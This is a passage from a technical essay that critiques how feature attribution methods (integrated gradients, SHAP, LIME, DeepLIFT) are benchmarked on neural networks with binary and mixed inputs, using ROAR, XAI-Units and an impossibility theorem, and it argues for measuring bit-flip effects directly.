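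Deletion tests have further problems with mixed inputs. Setting a bit to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0, so the test can't detect a method that wrongly ignores every "no" answer. Replacing one of two linked fields creates contradictory combinations, such as a record that lists someone as a non-smoker and gives their consumption as twenty cigarettes a day.

### Removal and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network after removing features. The tester replaces the top-ranked features with their training means in both the training and test data, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. A mean of 0.3 in a yes/no column is familiar to the new network because the column is now constant and the network trains on it.

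Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied ROAR to the Adult Income data, which has 104 numeric and one-hot columns, and to a credit card data set with 23 features. He removed between 5% and 50% of the columns and computed the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower area means a better ranking. Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, is gradient times input with a filter that keeps the directions in which gradients are large across the training data.

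| Method | Adult Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The five methods' areas differ by at most 0.0065 on Adult Income. Katakam calls this about 1.7% and concludes that all five find comparably important features. But the area would be 0.4075 if removing columns left the original accuracy of 81.5% unchanged, and about 0.38 if the model always predicted the lower income, which is right for about three quarters of people. The spread between methods is about a fifth of this realistic range. Even so, the ranking isn't consistent, since the two best methods on Adult Income are the two worst on the credit card data.

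ROAR is also of little use for checking individual explanations. It needs a single ranking for the whole data set, so Katakam took the absolute value of each applicant's scores, scaled them to sum to 1 and averaged them over the training set. If perfect scores were randomly shuffled among the applicants, the averages, the ranking and the ROAR result would stay the same, although nearly every explanation would be wrong.

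One-hot columns weaken the test further. If each employment option has its own column, removing "retired" loses no information, because only retired applicants have zeros in the other three columns. The first step on Adult Income removes only about five of the 104 columns, so it may remove very little information if the top-ranked columns belong to different groups. Retraining can also hide a feature's role in the original network. If a second box always matches $b$, the new network can use that box instead, even if the original relied heavily on $b$.

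### A bit that switches a weight

Hand-built networks avoid some of these problems because their behaviour is known exactly. In the XAI-Units benchmark, Lee and colleagues pair each such network with artificial data and also train ordinary networks on the same data. In the interaction unit, a bit $b$ selects one of two weights for a real input $r$. Leaving out any separate effect of the bit, the output is

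$$F(b, r) = \begin{cases} w_0\,r & \text{if } b = 0 \\ w_1\,r & \text{if } b = 1 \end{cases}$$

The reference answer uses a baseline of (0, 0), changes the bit first and then changes the real input:

$$a_b = F(b, 0) - F(0, 0) = 0, \qquad a_r = F(b, r) - F(b, 0) = w_b\,r$$

The bit always gets a score of 0, because switching it has no effect while $r$ is 0. In the gated example, the weights are 0 and 1, so a verified applicant with income $r$ gets a reference score of 0 for verification and $r$ for income, even though removing verification would reduce the output to 0.

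The Shapley value averages over both orders. When $b = 1$, it gives $(w_1 - w_0)r/2$ to the bit and $(w_0 + w_1)r/2$ to the real input, so both scores differ from the reference by $(w_1 - w_0)r/2$. According to XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features* documentation, the default weights lie between −1 and 1, and the bit is 0 half the time. If the weights are evenly spread and $r$ has a variance of 1, the expected squared error of an exact Shapley calculation is

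$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$$

Here 2/3 is the average of $(w_1 - w_0)^2$. XAI-Units' *Quickstart* reports a test run in which sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.069, with a standard deviation of 0.060. The choice of order in the reference answer can therefore account for the whole error.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment used ten features, 1,000 test points and five trials. The table gives the mean squared error for this unit and for a second unit in which a zero matters. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. The last row gives the error of the network's own predictions.

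| Method | Switched weight, hand-built | Switched weight, trained | Meaningful zero, hand-built | Meaningful zero, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.351 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
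| LIME, linear regression | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.230 |
| Network's predictions | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 1.100 |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients match the reference exactly on the hand-built network with the switched weight. The match depends on how that network behaves between the bit's two values. In the gated example, the network $r - \mathrm{ReLU}(r - 2b)$ gives the same outputs on valid inputs as the original, $\mathrm{ReLU}(r + Mb - M)$. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the new network's slope is 0 for $b$ and 1 for $r$, so integrated gradients gives (0, 1), the reference answer. On the original network with $M = 3$, integrated gradients gives (3/4, 1/4), a squared error of 0.56 for each input.

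The results on trained networks support this explanation. The error rises from 0 to 0.084 for integrated gradients and from 0 to 0.124 for gradient times input. Lee and colleagues attribute the generally higher errors on trained networks to imperfect training. But the Shapley error, which depends on the same networks' outputs at valid inputs, rises only from 0.073 to 0.074. Most of the rise for the gradient methods therefore probably comes from the networks' behaviour between the two values.

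Kernel SHAP's extra error, the gap between 0.128 and 0.073, probably arises because it sampled too few of the 1,024 possible sets of features. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that methods based on linear regression struggle with nonlinear models, but Kernel SHAP matches the exact Shapley values if it uses all the sets.

#### The same function with two reference answers

Another XAI-Units test has a bit that cancels a real input. With a weight of 1, the network outputs $r$ if $b = 0$ and 0 if $b = 1$. This is a special case of the switched weight, with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0$, but the reference answer for this unit changes the real input first and the bit second. At the input (1, 1), the two rules and the Shapley value give:

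| Rule | Score for $b$ | Score for $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Switched-weight unit | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation unit | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | −1/2 | 1/2 |

All three satisfy completeness. On the hand-built cancellation network, gradient methods give both inputs 0 because the ReLU is inactive. This counts as a failure in the cancellation unit but would be a perfect answer in the switched-weight unit. Against the cancellation reference, scores of zero should have four times the squared error of the Shapley value. In the main experiment, the error was 0.175 for the gradient methods and 0.055 for the sampled Shapley value, a ratio of 3.2. In the Quickstart run, it was 0.142 for DeepLIFT and 0.031 for the Shapley value, a ratio of 4.6.

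The flip effect of $b$ is −1, so the zeros are wrong for anyone who wants to know the effect of switching the bit back, whichever reference the benchmark uses. The cancellation reference also happens to be −1.

### A zero that matters

The second unit scored in the table above covers inputs where zero carries information. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0 and write that a method should ideally give it a nonzero score. XAI-Units' *datagenerator.pertinent_negatives* documentation describes a bit whose weight is multiplied by 10 when it is 0, so a bit with weight $w$ adds $10w$ to the output when it is 0 and $w$ when it is 1.

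The reference score is the change in output when the bit moves from its baseline value to its actual value. The documentation allows a baseline of zero or one:

| Value of the bit | Reference with baseline 0 | Reference with baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $9w$ |
| 1 | $-9w$ | 0 |

Lee and colleagues used the default baseline of 0, so a bit that equals 0 is already at its baseline and has a reference score of 0. The near-perfect results in the table therefore mean that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley methods gave the meaningful zero no credit, which is the failure the unit was designed to detect. Changing the baseline to 1 in both the methods and the reference would give the zero a score of $9w$.

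The large error of gradient times input comes from the method itself. The method gives every zero bit a score of 0, which matches the reference, so the error must come from bits that equal 1. For example, a network might compute $wx + 10w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ for a bit $x$. At $x = 1$ the ReLU's argument is 0, and standard software takes the ReLU's slope there to be 0. Gradient times input is then $w$, although moving the bit from 0 to 1 changes the output by $-9w$. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and gets $-9w$.

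The error of gradient times input falls from 11.9 to 0.95 on trained networks, but those networks predicted poorly. Their squared error averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over the five trials, so the differences between methods in that column are weak evidence.

### Truth about the data and truth about the network

Katakam also tested the five methods on artificial tasks with known answers. Each task has 20 real-valued inputs, of which five or six matter and the rest are noise. On the interaction task, the average rank correlation with the reference was 0.534 for AGOP-IxG, 0.466 for SHAP, 0.432 for integrated gradients, 0.431 for gradient times input and 0.230 for LIME.

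The reference for the nonlinear tasks is gradient times input, computed on the formula that generated the data. One class score in the interaction task is $x_0x_1 + x_2$. When all three inputs are 1, each has a reference share of 1/3. With a baseline of zero, exact Shapley values and integrated gradients are both 1/2, 1/2 and 1, or shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These shares would count as errors on the benchmark even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

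AGOP-IxG also gave noise inputs the smallest share of the total score, 40% in the interaction task compared with 50% for SHAP. Katakam counts this as an advantage, but the network may have used noise inputs to memorise some labels, since it reached 100% training accuracy even though the training labels contained random errors. If so, giving those inputs less weight would make the scores a less accurate account of the network, even though they would match the data better.

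The results don't carry over to mixed inputs either. In the gated example with half of all applicants verified and an average income of 0.5, AGOP-IxG gives $b$ a share of $M/(M+1)$ and $r$ a share of $1/(M+1)$ for a verified applicant with $r = 1$. The filter doesn't remove the dependence on $M$, because the gradient points in the same direction, $(M, 1)$, for every verified applicant.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a similar issue with suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but which a model uses to correct other inputs. Suppose a thermometer reads 1 degree too high in one of its two modes, and the mode is unrelated to the true temperature. A network can recover the temperature by subtracting the mode bit from the reading. The flip effect of the bit is then −1, although the bit alone carries no information about the temperature. The paper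 lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals among the methods that give such variables importance. This is a mistake if the scores are meant to describe the data, but not if they are meant to describe the network.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explicitly base the right answer on the network. Their benchmark covers black-and-white images, tables and time series. The reference score for each component is the change in output when that component is removed. They report significant limitations in nine widely used methods. In the gated example at (1, 1), their reference with removal to zero would be 1 for each input, which no method that satisfies completeness can match. The simulation studies of conditional Shapley estimators instead take the true conditional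 Shapley values as the right answer.

Real mixed data are easy to find. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) evaluates explanations of neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate subnetworks, on nine public data sets. Five are mixed, including German Credit, with seven continuous and 13 categorical features, and COMPAS, with two continuous and 11 categorical features. These data sets come without correct attributions, so they can't replace tests with known answers. Some are also small, such as Heart Disease, whose test set has 61 people.

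### An impossibility theorem

Even an exact calculation of a well-defined score may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who wants to infer from a feature's score how the output behaves when that feature changes slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

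The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the part of that interval the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

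Under these conditions, a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score. If a model depends on only one feature and the method uses a single baseline point $x'$, completeness and linearity force that feature's score to be $f(x) - f(x')$. Changing the function at $x'$ while keeping it fixed near $x$ can then produce any score. A model that rises at $x$ can therefore have the same score as one that falls there, so no rule for guessing the behaviour from the score can guarantee better results than guessing at random.

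This is a worst case over all models in the class, and the methods could do better on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. All the tabular tests used non-categorical features, so they provide no direct evidence about binary features.

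#### What the theorem implies for a flip

The theorem does not cover a single bit, because a bit has no interval around its value. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results only for discrete features that take more than a few values. If a network is a sum of functions of single features, a complete and linear score determines a bit's flip effect. With a baseline of 0, the score of a bit that equals 1 is its flip effect. If the baseline is instead a data set in which a share $p$ of people have a 1, its score is $(1-p)$ times the flip effect.

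Interactions remove this guarantee. Take the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) and these four functions:

| Function | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Flip effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $br$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(b + r)/2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $b + r - br$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2b + 2r - 3br$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give $b$ and $r$ a score of 1/2 each for all four functions. Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must do the same, since swapping $b$ and $r$ leaves each function unchanged. So when verification scores 1/2, removing it may lower the output, raise it or have no effect. The score correctly divides the difference from the baseline, but it can't replace measuring the effect of the flip.

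### Measuring the effect directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own reply to the theorem is to define the question precisely and run the model on the relevant inputs. For a real-valued feature, this takes repeated sampling. Suppose the slope is never steeper than 1, and the user wants to detect whether some change of up to 0.05 moves the output by 0.01. Their formula for the chance of detecting such a change with $n$ random evaluations is

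$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Five evaluations give a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features require about 20,000.

The exact effect of flipping a bit can be measured with one extra evaluation, so no sampling is needed. For a form with 36 yes/no fields, measuring each flip alone and every pair of flips takes 667 evaluations, including the original. Pairs can reveal interactions that single flips miss, such as when either of two fields is enough for approval. There are soon too many larger combinations to test them all, so the user has to decide which changes matter.
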